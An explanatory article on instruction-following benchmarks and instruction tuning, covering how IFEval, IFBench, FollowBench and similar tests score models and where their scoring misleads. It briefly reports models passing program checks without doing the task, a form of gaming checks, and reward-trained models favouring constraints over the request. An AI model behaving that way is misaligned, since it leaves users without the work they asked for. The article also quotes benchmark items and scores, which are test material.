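# Instruction-Following Benchmarks and What They Show About Instruction Tuning

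## Instruction tuning and the meanings of "following instructions"

A language model first learns only to continue text. Instruction tuning is further training to teach it to answer questions and carry out requests. Instruction-following benchmarks measure the result using a fixed set of requests and a rule for scoring the model's replies. Developers use the scores to compare models and to decide whether a change in training has helped.

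The same training can look like a clear success on one benchmark and seem to have barely worked on another. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. On IFEval, where a short program checks the answers, the share of requests with every condition met rose from 30.5% to 33.5%. On FollowBench, where another language model does much of the checking, the corresponding share rose from 38.8% to 55.8%.

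### What a base model does with a request

A base model is a model trained only to continue text. Its developers feed it a very large amount of writing, much of it from the internet, and adjust it to give a high probability to the next token, which may be a word or a piece of one. This training doesn't distinguish instructions from other text. A request typed into a base model is the opening of a document, and the output is a plausible continuation, which may or may not be an answer.

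Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, give examples from GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI built with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). When they told it in French to write a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more writing assignments, such as a story about a child curious about the games of the gods and one about a young man in a distant era. When they asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it produced four multiple-choice options and stopped. Both outputs are reasonable as continuations, since writing exercises often come in lists and questions about code often come from exams.

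The researchers chose these prompts to make the point, and GPT-3 still answered the coding question about half the time. So a base model can often do the task, given the right text around the request. A common method is the few-shot prompt, which puts example requests and answers before the real request. OpenAI thought its tuning mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because the tuning used less than 2% of the computing power and data used in the original training. These existing abilities are one reason base models score well above zero on instruction-following tests.

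### The stages of tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. People, or a stronger model, write good answers to a set of requests, and the developers train the model to imitate those answers. The model still learns by predicting the next word, but the text now consists of requests followed by answers.

Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers to the same request, one marked better and one marked worse. Training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. The usual method today is direct preference optimisation (DPO). The marks can come from people, a language model acting as judge, or a reward model, which is trained to predict which answers people prefer.

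In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's answer, and the result is the reward that training increases. The program might compare the answer to a sum with the known solution, or count whether a text stays under 100 words. This reward is exact and takes little compute to produce. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* points out that such rewards cover correctness and format but leave out qualities like style or staying on topic.

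Developers combine these stages in different ways. The WildChat experiment above used only SFT, while many released models have gone through several rounds of different kinds of training. All of them are called "instruction-tuned", so a reader cannot tell from the label alone what the training rewarded.

### InstructGPT and its two kinds of label

The claim that tuning makes models better at following instructions is most closely associated with InstructGPT, a family of models that Ouyang and colleagues made from GPT-3. OpenAI's public announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), called the models "much better at following instructions than GPT-3". Other groups had already tuned models on academic language tasks rewritten as instructions, whereas OpenAI worked mainly with requests that its own customers had submitted.

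The company hired about 40 contractors, whom the paper calls labellers. They first wrote model answers for SFT, on a set of about 13,000 prompts. Then they ranked batches of four to nine answers to the same prompt, and each ranking supplied between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. From these the researchers trained a reward model, which gives any answer a single number r. The difference between two such numbers stands for the odds that a labeller would prefer one answer to the other:

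P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Two answers with equal scores have an even chance, and a lead of one point corresponds to a chance of about 73%. In the last step, reinforcement learning pushed the model towards answers with high r, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model. (DPO, which came later, trains on the pairs directly and skips the separate reward model.)

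Labellers evaluated the models by comparing their answers to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time (± 3 points), and to those of GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt 71% of the time (± 4 points). The second comparison is fairer because the few-shot prompt helps the base model respond to the input as a request. Labellers preferred even the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

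Labellers also assessed each answer individually. They rated its quality from 1 to 7 and answered a series of yes-or-no questions, including whether it failed to follow the correct instruction or task and whether it satisfied an explicit constraint in the instruction, such as "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less." InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 on both of these yes-or-no measures. Ouyang and colleagues published the results as bar charts averaged over the three model sizes, without a headline percentage like the one for preference, so the size of the improvement on constraints is much less clear than its direction.

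The announcement's evidence of how well the models follow instructions is the preference comparison, which is a broad measure. The guidelines for the final evaluation ranked truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks, and the tie-breaking question was "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant". On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of answers and GPT-3 in 41%. The 85% preference rate could therefore partly reflect fewer invented facts, as well as closer adherence to the request. The researchers also noticed that InstructGPT got worse when an instruction contained several explicit constraints, such as a request for a list of ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. A model could have this weakness and still win most comparisons.

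### Four targets under one name

The InstructGPT forms and guidelines already contain four meanings of "following instructions". An answer can meet the explicit constraints exactly, do the main task, serve the purpose behind the request, or be the answer that people prefer. The guidelines described the third as answering the question that users "meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it".

A user might ask a model for a note to their landlord, in under 40 words, saying that the boiler is broken. A reply that repeats the word "boiler" ten times meets the word limit but is not a note. The reply "Dear landlord, the boiler is broken. Regards" meets the limit and does the task as stated, but it does not ask for a repair, which the tenant presumably wants. A courteous 60-word note that says when the fault began and asks for a visit this week would probably get the boiler fixed, but it breaks the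 word limit, which is the only explicit constraint in the request.

Of the last two notes, many readers would prefer the 60-word one without counting its words. But if the tenant set the limit because the landlord's repair form cuts off longer messages, then the limit was part of the purpose and the long note is useless. An outside judge cannot tell this from the request. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, since their labellers had not written the prompts and could only guess what the writers intended. The labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

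Preference also differs from the other three targets because it is relative. One of two bad answers still wins a comparison, so a high win rate over GPT-3 does not show how many of the winning answers did what the user had asked. Labellers can also reward habits that do users little good. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, then went through several possibilities. The researchers suspected that this was partly because they had told labellers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty.

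Real tests have given credit to replies like "boiler" repeated ten times. In *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Shbita (2026) tested a dummy model that always output the same meaningless string, such as "AAA". It scored 17.55 on IFEval, compared with 19.72 for GPT-2, a real though very old language model. The string happened to meet some of the format and length conditions, and the scoring had no penalty for ignoring the task.

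### Turning a concept into a test

To operationalise a concept is to replace it with a procedure that produces a measurement. Physical fitness, for example, can be operationalised as the time someone takes to run five kilometres or as the heaviest weight they can lift. Both measurements can be accurate and repeatable, yet a training plan made up entirely of running will improve the first a good deal and the second hardly at all. These results don't contradict each other, but it would be a mistake to report either as the plan's effect on fitness in general.

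Designing an instruction-following benchmark means deciding what counts as success, who or what checks for it, and how to add up the results. The last choice can matter a lot. If ten answers each meet one of their two constraints, the score is 50% when counting constraints met but zero when counting fully compliant answers.

The choice of requests matters as well. Ouyang and colleagues tuned two further copies of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, collections of academic tasks with instructions attached. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN copy's 78% of the time and to the T0 copy's 79% of the time. The researchers attributed this partly to the emphasis in academic collections on tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up only about 18% of requests from OpenAI's customers, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.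 All three models had trained on instructions, but only InstructGPT had trained on the kind of request used in the test, so a test built from classification tasks could have come out differently.

*Instruction-Tuned, but Not More Verifiable Instruction-Following* (Zou, 2026) treats disagreement between benchmarks as normal, because they define following instructions in different ways and there is no reason to assume in advance that they will agree. Zhou and Shbita are more critical. They regard following complex instructions as an ill-defined task, with no fixed standard of success, and argue that current scores mix up different kinds of failure and may not measure the intended ability. They want designers to state which aspects of an answer a test covers and to report those aspects separately.

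The two positions disagree less than they seem to. If IFEval and FollowBench measure different things, Qwen2.5-7B may have improved a lot on one and only slightly on the other, and both results can be correct. But a test may still measure its own target poorly, and finding that out requires checking the test directly, as with the dummy model.

### Judge models

A program can count words or look for a comma, but it cannot easily tell whether a note to a landlord is polite, and paying people to read every answer is slow and expensive. Many benchmarks therefore use a judge model, a language model that scores the answers of other models. The benchmark's software prompts the judge with the request, the answer and a question about the answer. The judge then generates a verdict, which may be a yes or no on a single constraint, a number on a scale, or a choice between two answers, depending on the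 test. A judge model is usually a general-purpose model working from written directions, unlike a reward model, which is trained specifically to predict preferences.

The wording of the question given to a judge model can completely change its verdict. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* gives the example of a request to translate a greeting into Spanish. One answer was a correct translation, and the other was a jumble of fragments from several languages. A judge given only a general instruction to rate the answer scored both 100 out of 100, and a checking program also passed both. When asked specific questions, such as whether the text was an accurate and complete translation, the same judge model gave the correct answer 95.2 and the jumble 0.

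Language-model judges, by contrast, are unreliable at mechanical checks, such as whether a text contains the letter R at least three times, which a line of code settles exactly. Their verdicts also vary from run to run. The researchers in the translation example averaged 25 scores from the judge for each question, which took considerable computing time. Zhou and Shbita found that scores on ComplexBench, a test that relies partly on a judge, moved by up to 2% when the same judge scored the same answers again with a different random seed. A one-point gap between two models on such a test could easily be noise from the judge.

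## Tests checked by a program: IFEval and IFBench

IFEval, a Google benchmark from November 2023, avoids the weaknesses of judge models by scoring only constraints that code can check. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) called these constraints "verifiable instructions" in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. They argued that human ratings are hard to reproduce and that a weak judge model gives misleading scores. IFEval's prompts also contain many requests with no clear standard of success, such as writing "with a funny tone", but these don't count towards the score.

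### Building IFEval

The benchmark has 25 types of constraint in nine groups. The keyword types require or forbid certain words, or set how often a word or letter appears. Others set the number of words, sentences or paragraphs, or require a format such as bullet points, a title in double angle brackets or JSON (a standard layout for data). Some govern capital letters, the language of the answer or its closing phrase, and one bans commas. Of two stranger types, one requires the model to repeat the request word for word before answering it, and the other requires two different answers separated by six asterisks. Zhou and colleagues chose types they thought were easy to check or common in practice, and noted that the list would be trivial to extend.

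Each type is a template. The word-count template can produce a request for 450 to 500 words or one for at most 150, and its wording also varies. Varying the wording makes it easier to tell whether a model can follow a constraint or has only learned to respond to one phrasing. Constraints are not attached at random to requests such as "write an essay", which would have been simpler, because some would contradict each other (five paragraphs in under 20 words).

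The researchers therefore built the prompts in four steps. They first added one to three randomly chosen constraints to each base request. Then they used few-shot prompting to find and remove illogical combinations, and again to rephrase the remaining prompts. Finally, they checked and edited every prompt by hand.

This produced 541 prompts. One asks for a rap telling professionals how to get babies to sleep through the night, with a title in double angle brackets, at least two highlighted passages, and a postscript starting with "P.P.S". Another asks for the difference between "the Apple and Albania", written as an email with at least six placeholders in square brackets. Zhou and Shbita describe the prompts as unnatural, and few people would probably type the second one.

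### Four scores from the same answers

For each constraint, the code returns a pass or a fail. There are two ways to add up the results:

- Instruction-level accuracy is the number of constraints met, divided by the number of constraints in all the prompts.
- Prompt-level accuracy is the number of prompts whose answer meets every constraint, divided by the number of prompts.

The rap prompt has three constraints. Suppose a model meets each of them 80% of the time, and that meeting one doesn't affect its chance of meeting another. Its instruction-level accuracy on prompts like this is 80%, but the chance that an answer meets all three constraints is only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, or about 51%. Real failures may not be independent, so prompt-level accuracy could be anywhere from 40%, if no answer breaks more than one constraint, to 80%, if every failing answer breaks all three. Instruction-level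 accuracy alone is therefore fairly little help in estimating how often a user would get everything they asked for.

Each of these measures has a strict and a loose version. Strict accuracy checks the response exactly as the model wrote it. Loose accuracy allows for harmless additions by using three clean-ups, which remove the asterisks that mark bold or italic text, the first line (which might be "Sure, here it is:"), and the last line (which might be "Hope it helps."). Applying or skipping each clean-up gives eight versions of the text, including the original. A constraint passes if any version meets it, so loose accuracy can never be lower than strict accuracy.

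Zhou and colleagues published all four scores for OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 S, the small version of PaLM 2.

| Score (2023) | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 S |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level strict | 76.89% | 43.07% |
| Prompt-level loose | 79.30% | 46.95% |
| Instruction-level strict | 83.57% | 55.76% |
| Instruction-level loose | 85.37% | 59.11% |

The IFEval paper warns against comparing GPT-4 and PaLM 2 S directly because they differ greatly in size. The differences among each model's own scores matter more now that both models are outdated. For example, 76.89% and 85.37% are both correct figures for GPT-4's IFEval score. The clean-ups changed the verdict on 13 of GPT-4's 541 answers and 21 of PaLM 2 S's. Counting constraints instead of prompts made a bigger difference, though smaller than in the worked example because many prompts have only one constraint.

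### What the code leaves out

None of the four scores depends on whether the model did the task. Zhou and Shbita give the example of a prompt that asks for a story from a man's perspective, with some conversation and no more than two uses of the letter i. The only check for this prompt counts the letter i, so an answer of any single letter passes.

Zhou and Shbita also ran their "AAA" dummy model on the whole benchmark. It scored 17.55 in each of several runs, about two points below GPT-2, and passed mainly on constraints about length, letter frequency and keywords. Many of IFEval's constraints are upper limits or prohibitions, such as writing fewer than 300 words, avoiding the word "flea" or using no commas, so an almost empty answer satisfies them. They don't state which of the four scores they used, but the useful part of the scale evidently begins well above zero.

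A low IFEval score is therefore better evidence of poor instruction following than a high score is of good instruction following. A model that uses commas when asked not to has failed to follow the instruction, unless the checker made an error, but a model that avoids them may still have written something useless. In practice, most models do attempt the task. The risk of useless answers is greater when developers train a model on the checks themselves, because an answer that passes without doing the task then earns the full reward.

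### Wrong verdicts

Code that counts exactly can still produce the wrong result. Zhou and colleagues discuss an instruction to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake". If a model puts the sentence about the cake in bold, the raw text has two asterisks on either side of it, so a simple string match fails the email even though a reader would see the requested ending. The loose score is meant to catch false negatives like this.

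However, the loose score produces false positives. Suppose the limit is 100 words and the answer has 110, including 15 in the first line. Removing that line leaves 95 words, so the answer passes even though the user received 110. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this problem with word counts and treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

Another oddity in the definition is that the code looks for a passing version of the answer separately for each constraint. For example, a prompt might ask for a postscript and at most 100 words, and an answer might exceed the limit only because of the postscript on its last line. The original text passes the postscript check, and the version without its last line passes the word limit. The answer therefore counts as fully compliant at prompt level, even though no single version meets both constraints.

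Third-party versions of the checker can add errors. The documentation for context-bench's *IFEvalChecker*, a minor third-party tool, lists 19 supported types, and the tool counts any type it doesn't recognise as passed, so any answer would satisfy the other six of IFEval's 25 types. The tool also labels its all-or-nothing score "strict" and the fraction of constraints met "loose". That is the difference between prompt-level and instruction-level scoring, so its "loose" score measures something different from the "loose" score in Google's code. It is much less clear how common checker errors are overall, because Zhou and colleagues describe two kinds of error without giving a rate for either.

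### IFBench: 58 new constraint types

By 2025 IFEval had become the standard test of its kind, and models with as few as two billion parameters were scoring above 80%. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Washington, suspected that developers had been training models for its 25 types of constraint. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, they introduced IFBench to test how well models follow checkable constraints they were not trained on.

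IFBench has 58 constraint types, none of them among IFEval's 25. Some came from users outside the team, who described constraints they had tried on chatbots, and the researchers wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying. They kept the ones that a Python function could check easily. The types include:

- using at least a given number of different conjunctions
- keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions
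- starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet
- using only words whose length is a prime number
- including at least ten palindromes of five letters or more

For most types, the researchers attached the constraint to a real user's request from WildChat conversations that the collection's makers had not released, so developers could not have trained on these requests by downloading the public data. The exception is a "custom" group of self-contained tasks, such as counting from 10 to 50 but printing only multiples of 7. Annotators checked that each constraint suited its request, since a constraint about code makes no sense in a summary. The test has 300 prompts with one or two constraints each, and uses the same strict and loose scoring as IFEval. In a separate multi-turn version, the model sees a request and an answer to it, then has to rewrite the answer to meet a constraint.

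A separate benchmark for reward models is also called IFBench. A third benchmark, *IF-RewardBench* (2026), measures how well judge models rank several answers by how closely they follow an instruction.

Models scored much lower on Pyatkin and colleagues' IFBench than on IFEval. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B, all leading models at the time, scored below 50% on IFBench. Tülu 3 8B, a small open model from Ai2, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. The main exception was OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering. Ai2 lists its scores as 95.0% on IFEval and 69.3% on IFBench.

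Like IFEval, IFBench doesn't score how well an answer does the underlying task. Pyatkin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate how well each answer served the request with its constraint removed, and compared those ratings with the program's verdicts for four finished models. Accuracy on the constraints tracked answer quality best for Tülu 3 70B. The relationship was most negative for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, whose answers tended to serve the request worse when they met the constraints. The researchers concluded that this model concentrates on the constraint at the expense of the main instruction. That focus would count in its favor in a ranking based on constraints alone.

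More elaborate constraints also need more elaborate code, which can go wrong in more ways. Stanford AIMS Lab's *IFBench* page shows sample answers from a test run and whether each passed. One prompt, about whether Europeans must tear down their own heritage to build others up, requires quotations nested three levels deep, alternating between double and single quotation marks. The checker passed an answer with only two levels, probably because a simple counter would count the apostrophes in "it's" and "one's" as single quotation marks. Another sample requires the 2:1 ratio of statements to questions in a proof about metric spaces. The model's response had sections headed "Declarative Statement" and "Interrogative Statement", but it failed.

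### Overfitting or harder constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues interpret the gap between the two tests as overfitting, meaning that models have learned IFEval's particular constraints without the general skill. They write in their abstract that most models "strongly overfit". On this view, the new constraints must account for the drop, because the task and scoring are the same on both tests.

There is good evidence that developers trained for IFEval's constraint types. Pyatkin and colleagues note that, according to its technical report, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B was trained on data that combined synthetic requests with constraints from IFEval's own list. Zhou and Shbita report that a dataset used for Tülu 3 also follows IFEval's structure. What models learn this way can be narrow. In one experiment, Pyatkin and colleagues trained a model with limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested it with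 limits of 1 to 20, splitting other constraints in the same way. It did consistently worse than models trained on the tested range. Zhou and Shbita also cite a finding by Dong and colleagues that rewording or reordering the prompts can lower IFEval scores by up to 61.8%.

But IFBench's constraints are also harder, because Pyatkin and colleagues set out to include challenging ones. Many people would find it difficult to write a sensible paragraph using only words of prime length. Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation for the low scores, because all the constraint types were equally new and a model should then do about equally badly on each. In the paper's breakdown, an intermediate version of Tülu 3 scored 45.3% on counting constraints, 35.2% on format, 13.3% on sentences and 7.0% on words, the group that contains the prime lengths and palindromes.

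Comparing similar skills on the two tests gives a rough idea of how much difficulty matters. The same model scored 68.6% on IFEval's length constraints, which mostly require counting, and 45.3% on IFBench's counting group. That drop of about 23 points is much smaller than the overall drop of about 56 points, from 81.1% on IFEval to 25.5% on IFBench. Even the smaller drop is partly due to difficulty, because the counting group includes unusual constraints such as making every nth word French. Overfitting may well be real, then, and still account for less than half of the overall drop in this model's score.

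GPT-4's first result also counts against the stronger reading. It scored 76.89% in November 2023, when IFEval was new and no developer could have trained for its particular mix of constraints, so a model could evidently get close to 80% without special preparation. Running models from before that date on IFBench would help separate the two explanations. If their scores drop as far as those of later models with the same IFEval score, the new constraints are simply harder. A noticeably smaller drop would point to overfitting in the later models.

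Small models from 2026 offer some evidence in both directions. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-VL-3B for Better and Faster Vision Capabilities for the Edge* announces a model small enough to run on a phone or laptop and compares several such models on both tests, all answering without reasoning first. Liquid AI's larger LFM2.5-8B-A1B does reason first. Its model card, reproduced on AlphaNeural's *LFM2.5 8B A1B* page, gives scores for the model and its predecessor.

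| Model | IFEval | IFBench | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL 3.5 2B | 32.4 | 24.4 | Liquid AI |
| LFM2-VL-3B | 72.9 | 20.8 | Liquid AI |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 82.3 | 25.8 | Liquid AI |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 87.9 | 39.2 | Liquid AI |
| LFM2-8B-A1B | 79.4 | 26.0 | AlphaNeural |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | 91.8 | 56.5 | AlphaNeural |

The first and third rows are the most surprising. LFM2.5-VL-3B leads InternVL 3.5 2B by 50 points on IFEval but by less than two on IFBench. If IFBench were just a harder test of the same skill, the lead should be clearer there, so it seems to reflect a skill specific to IFEval's instruction types. The small gap on IFBench could also be a floor effect. Four of the six models score between 20% and 26% on IFBench, and the run on the Stanford page scored 28%, which might mean that almost any model can handle about a quarter of the prompts and the rest are too hard for all the weaker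 ones. IFBench would then be unable to separate models in the range where IFEval separates them best.

The last two rows fit the difficulty explanation better. From one version to the next, the score rose 12 points on IFEval and 30 on IFBench. Liquid AI credits reasoning, more initial training and large-scale reinforcement learning. Reasoning should help most with constraints that need planning or counting, since the model can draft an answer and check it before replying. But the company may also have used new constraints in the reinforcement learning, and we can't tell from the scores how much each change contributed.

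Models that did well on IFEval in 2025 often did badly on other constraints that a program can check, so an IFEval score does not measure constraint following in general. This is the safest conclusion, and it is narrower than the one in the abstract. Overfitting explains some of the gap, but nobody has yet separated its effect from that of difficulty.

### How far each test is saturated

IFEval is saturated, meaning that scores are so high, or so close together, that it no longer separates the models people want to compare. LLM Reference's *IFEval* page collects scores from developers' own model cards. In November 2026 it listed 96.66% for Liquid AI's LFM3-1.7B, 96.5% for Sarvam-105B-1711 from the Indian company Sarvam and 92.4% for LG's K-EXAONE 2.0. Going by their names, these models have about 1.7 billion, 105 billion and 750 billion parameters, so the smallest has the highest score and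 the largest the lowest.

Sarvam's figure is prompt-level strict accuracy, the hardest of the four scores, averaged over four attempts. At that score, the model fails about 19 of the 541 prompts. Sarvam's and Liquid AI's scores differ by less than one prompt. With so few failures, errors in the checker and defects in individual prompts could easily determine the order at the top.

IFBench took less than a year to reach a similar point among the leading models. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own tests of AI models, removed IFBench from its overall index because the benchmark no longer separated those models well enough. In late November, the company's *IFBench Benchmark* page listed Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by an earlier Grok model and MiniMax-M3, both with 82.9%. The gap between first and second place is about one prompt in 300. For a score near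 83% on a test of this size, the choice of prompts alone gives a margin of error of about four points either way. A place near the top of IFBench is also weak evidence of a model's general ability, since MiniMax-M3 was 12 points behind Claude Opus 4.8 on the company's overall index in June.

Scores of around 83% still leave about 50 failed prompts, so IFBench has more room for improvement than IFEval. It also remains useful for smaller models, whose scores in the table range from 21% to 57%. Alibaba's mid-sized Qwen3.5-27B has self-reported scores of 95.0% on IFEval and 76.5% on IFBench, according to LLM Stats and its *IFBench* page. That gap of about 18 points is much smaller than the gaps of 50 or more that were common in 2025.

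Developers' figures are not always comparable. Liquid AI's public dashboard reports prompt-level loose accuracy averaged over five attempts at each prompt, according to the company's *IFBench* page. Sarvam reports strict accuracy on IFEval, and many entries on LLM Reference give no metric. Reasoning models add another possible difference, because the evaluator has to remove the reasoning before checking the answer. Otherwise a single comma in the reasoning could make the answer fail a prompt that bans commas.

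The rise in IFBench scores is also harder to interpret than the first results. Pyatkin and colleagues published the 58 constraint types, the code that checks them, and 29 more types intended for training, so any developer can now train for IFBench as others had trained for IFEval. A score of 83% in 2026 may come from a better general ability to meet constraints or from practice on these particular ones. Telling the two apart would require new constraints that no developer has seen.

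## Tests in which a judge checks each constraint: FollowBench and its successors

IFEval and IFBench leave out requests that code cannot check, such as writing like Shakespeare or tailoring an answer to a parent who works from home. Other tests cover such requests by using a judge model to mark each constraint separately as a pass or a fail. These tests can therefore add up results much as IFEval does, but their scores are only as reliable as the judge.

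### FollowBench's five levels

*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adds constraints to ordinary requests one at a time, from one constraint at level 1 to five at level 5. For example, "Recommend 5 films to me" becomes a request for five Chinese films at level 1, and for five Chinese films released before 1990 at level 2. The 820 instructions come from 164 starting requests, each with five levels.

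There are five kinds of constraint, and most groups add the same kind at every level. A sixth, mixed category combines several kinds.

| Kind | Instructions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 125 | the films must be Chinese and date from before 1990 |
| Situation | 110 | the user wants to be more productive, but works from home with a small child |
| Style | 150 | explain how US states got their names, in Shakespeare's style and with some humour |
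| Format | 150 | a table with two columns and at most 20 words per explanation |
| Example | 200 | follow the pattern in some worked examples and ignore examples that break it |
| Mixed | 85 | a text in a set format that must include certain keywords |

A program scores the closed tasks, which have a known answer, such as extracting facts from a document or solving a word problem. GPT-4 judges the open-ended instructions, which make up nearly half of the total and include all those about style. Its prompt contains the starting request, every later version up to the current level, and the model's response. GPT-4 must identify each added constraint and end with a list of yes-or-no verdicts. Showing all the versions makes it easier to tell the constraints apart.

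### Hard, soft and consistent scores

Suppose a model answers m instructions at level n, so each has n constraints. Let s(i, j) be 1 if the answer to instruction i meets constraint j, and 0 if it doesn't. FollowBench defines two scores for the level:

Hard satisfaction rate = (1/m) × Σᵢ Πⱼ s(i, j)

Soft satisfaction rate = (1/(m × n)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ s(i, j)

The product in the hard rate is 1 only if the answer meets every constraint, so the hard rate is the same measure as IFEval's prompt-level accuracy. The soft rate is the share of individual constraints met, like IFEval's instruction-level accuracy. At level 1 the two rates are equal.

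The third score, consistent satisfaction levels, follows each starting request up through its versions. Let S(i, n) be 1 if the model meets all the constraints at level n of request i, and let g be the number of starting requests:

Consistent satisfaction levels = (1/g) × Σᵢ argmaxₗ [ l × S(i, 1) × … × S(i, l) ]

The argmax is the level l that makes the bracket largest. For a model that passes levels 1, 2, 4 and 5 of a request but fails level 3, the bracket is 1 at level 1 and 2 at level 2. From level 3 onwards it is 0, because the failure multiplies everything after it by zero. The consistent level is therefore 2, even though the model passed four levels out of five. (If a model fails level 1, every bracket is 0 and the formula has no unique answer. The sensible reading is a consistent level of 0.)

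Patterns like this are common, because the model writes a new answer at each level. When GPT-4 failed a level, it failed the later ones only 42.2% of the time. Its hard rate even rose between levels 3 and 4, from 70.8% to 73.9%.

| Model (2023) | Hard rate, level 1 | Hard rate, level 5 | Soft rate, level 5 | Consistent levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84.7% | 61.9% | 72.3% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.3% | 53.2% | 67.1% | 2.9 |
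| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 59.9% | 37.9% | 53.2% | 2.1 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 60.9% | 21.4% | 45.0% | 1.6 |

GPT-4 met all five constraints in 61.9% of the level-5 instructions, so the last column doesn't support Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that even the best models can follow only about three constraints. A model can also average 3.3 by passing all five levels of many requests and failing others near the start. If GPT-4 had missed constraints independently of one another, a soft rate of 72.3% would have left only about 20% of its level-5 answers fully compliant. Its failures must have been concentrated in particular requests, so describing the limit as a number of constraints is misleading.

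The published score for each level is the average of the six category scores, regardless of category size. Each level has only 17 mixed instructions, so each one is worth about one point of that level's score, while each of the 40 example instructions is worth 0.4. A gap of two or three points between models at one level can therefore result from a few answers.

### Reasoning and pattern-copying

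Half of FollowBench's situation instructions are reasoning tasks, such as maths word problems, questions about time and space, and writing code. The "constraints" added to these tasks are facts that the model has to take into account, rather than constraints in the ordinary sense. A model can therefore fail an item by reasoning incorrectly, without disobeying an instruction.

In FollowBench's example items, the prompt contains several questions with answers, followed by a new question for the model. At level 1 they all share one layout. At each higher level, one more of the worked examples has a different layout, and the model should still answer in the layout that goes with its own question. The prompt doesn't have to state this rule, so the model has to infer it from the pattern. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models find this hard because developers usually train them on clean, uniform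 examples.

IFEval has no counterpart to FollowBench's example items or to the reasoning half of its situation items. With all six categories weighted equally, these items make up about a quarter of the overall FollowBench score. A model could gain several points on them by reasoning better or copying patterns more reliably, without getting any better at obeying explicit conditions. Base models can also copy patterns, since few-shot prompting depends on it. When a model improves on FollowBench but not on IFEval, the category scores are the first place to look for an explanation.

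### InFoBench and ComplexBench: questions written in advance

FollowBench's judge has to identify each constraint before checking it. In *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024), experts identified the constraints beforehand, splitting 500 requests into 2,250 yes-or-no questions. A second expert checked each request's list of questions, called a rubric. One request asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, each starting with "CUSTOMER" and a number, and then a two-sentence summary. Its rubric has eight questions, and the answer to the one about length is "no" if even one review runs to two sentences.

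The first question in this rubric is whether the text includes any hotel reviews. IFEval has no such check. The dummy answer "AAA" earned points on IFEval but would fail all eight questions in this rubric.

InFoBench's score, the decomposed requirements following ratio, is the share of all questions that the judge answers "yes". Like instruction-level accuracy, it can be high even when many requests are not fully satisfied. GPT-4 satisfied 89.1% of the questions in InFoBench's Hard Set, which averages 6.3 questions per request. If its failures were independent, it would have fully satisfied fewer than half of those requests. Over the whole test, the six models that Qin and colleagues compared scored between 78.4% and 89.4%, and all six did worst on numerical and linguistic constraints.

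A flat list of questions also ignores how parts of a request depend on one another. To address this, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024) introduced ComplexBench in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*. Its 1,150 instructions include chains of tasks and conditional requests. In one, a model must describe the *Mona Lisa* in English if the painting contains an animal, and in Chinese otherwise. The painting contains no animal, so if a model chooses English, ComplexBench marks every question that belongs to that branch as failed, even if the description is excellent.

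GPT-4 scored 88.1% on ComplexBench's simple combinations of constraints and 67.5% on requests with both chains and conditions. Part of this drop comes from the scoring rule, since one early mistake fails all the questions that depend on it. But when Wen and colleagues compared pairs of answers, using the rule raised the agreement between their scores and people's choices from 57.4% to 61.4%.

### AdvancedIF and current scores

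Newer tests use longer rubrics and whole conversations. For *AdvancedIF*, a benchmark from Meta, He, Li and colleagues (2025) had experts write all 1,645 prompts and their rubrics by hand. The prompts include 402 single requests, 736 conversations in which earlier instructions still apply, and 507 cases with a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message. The writers kept only prompts on which a model had failed in the final turn, so the test is harder than a random sample of conversations.

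In one conversation, the user asks for five to eight hikes in the Ozarks. The judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, uses a rubric to check whether each trail name is a bold, italic and underlined header, whether the hikes run from shortest to longest, and whether the new answer replaces two trails from the previous one. The answer passes only if it satisfies every item.

| Model, with reasoning (2025) | Single requests | Conversations | System prompts | Average |
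|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.9% | 73.9% | 72.8% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 73.3% | 67.3% | 74.7% |
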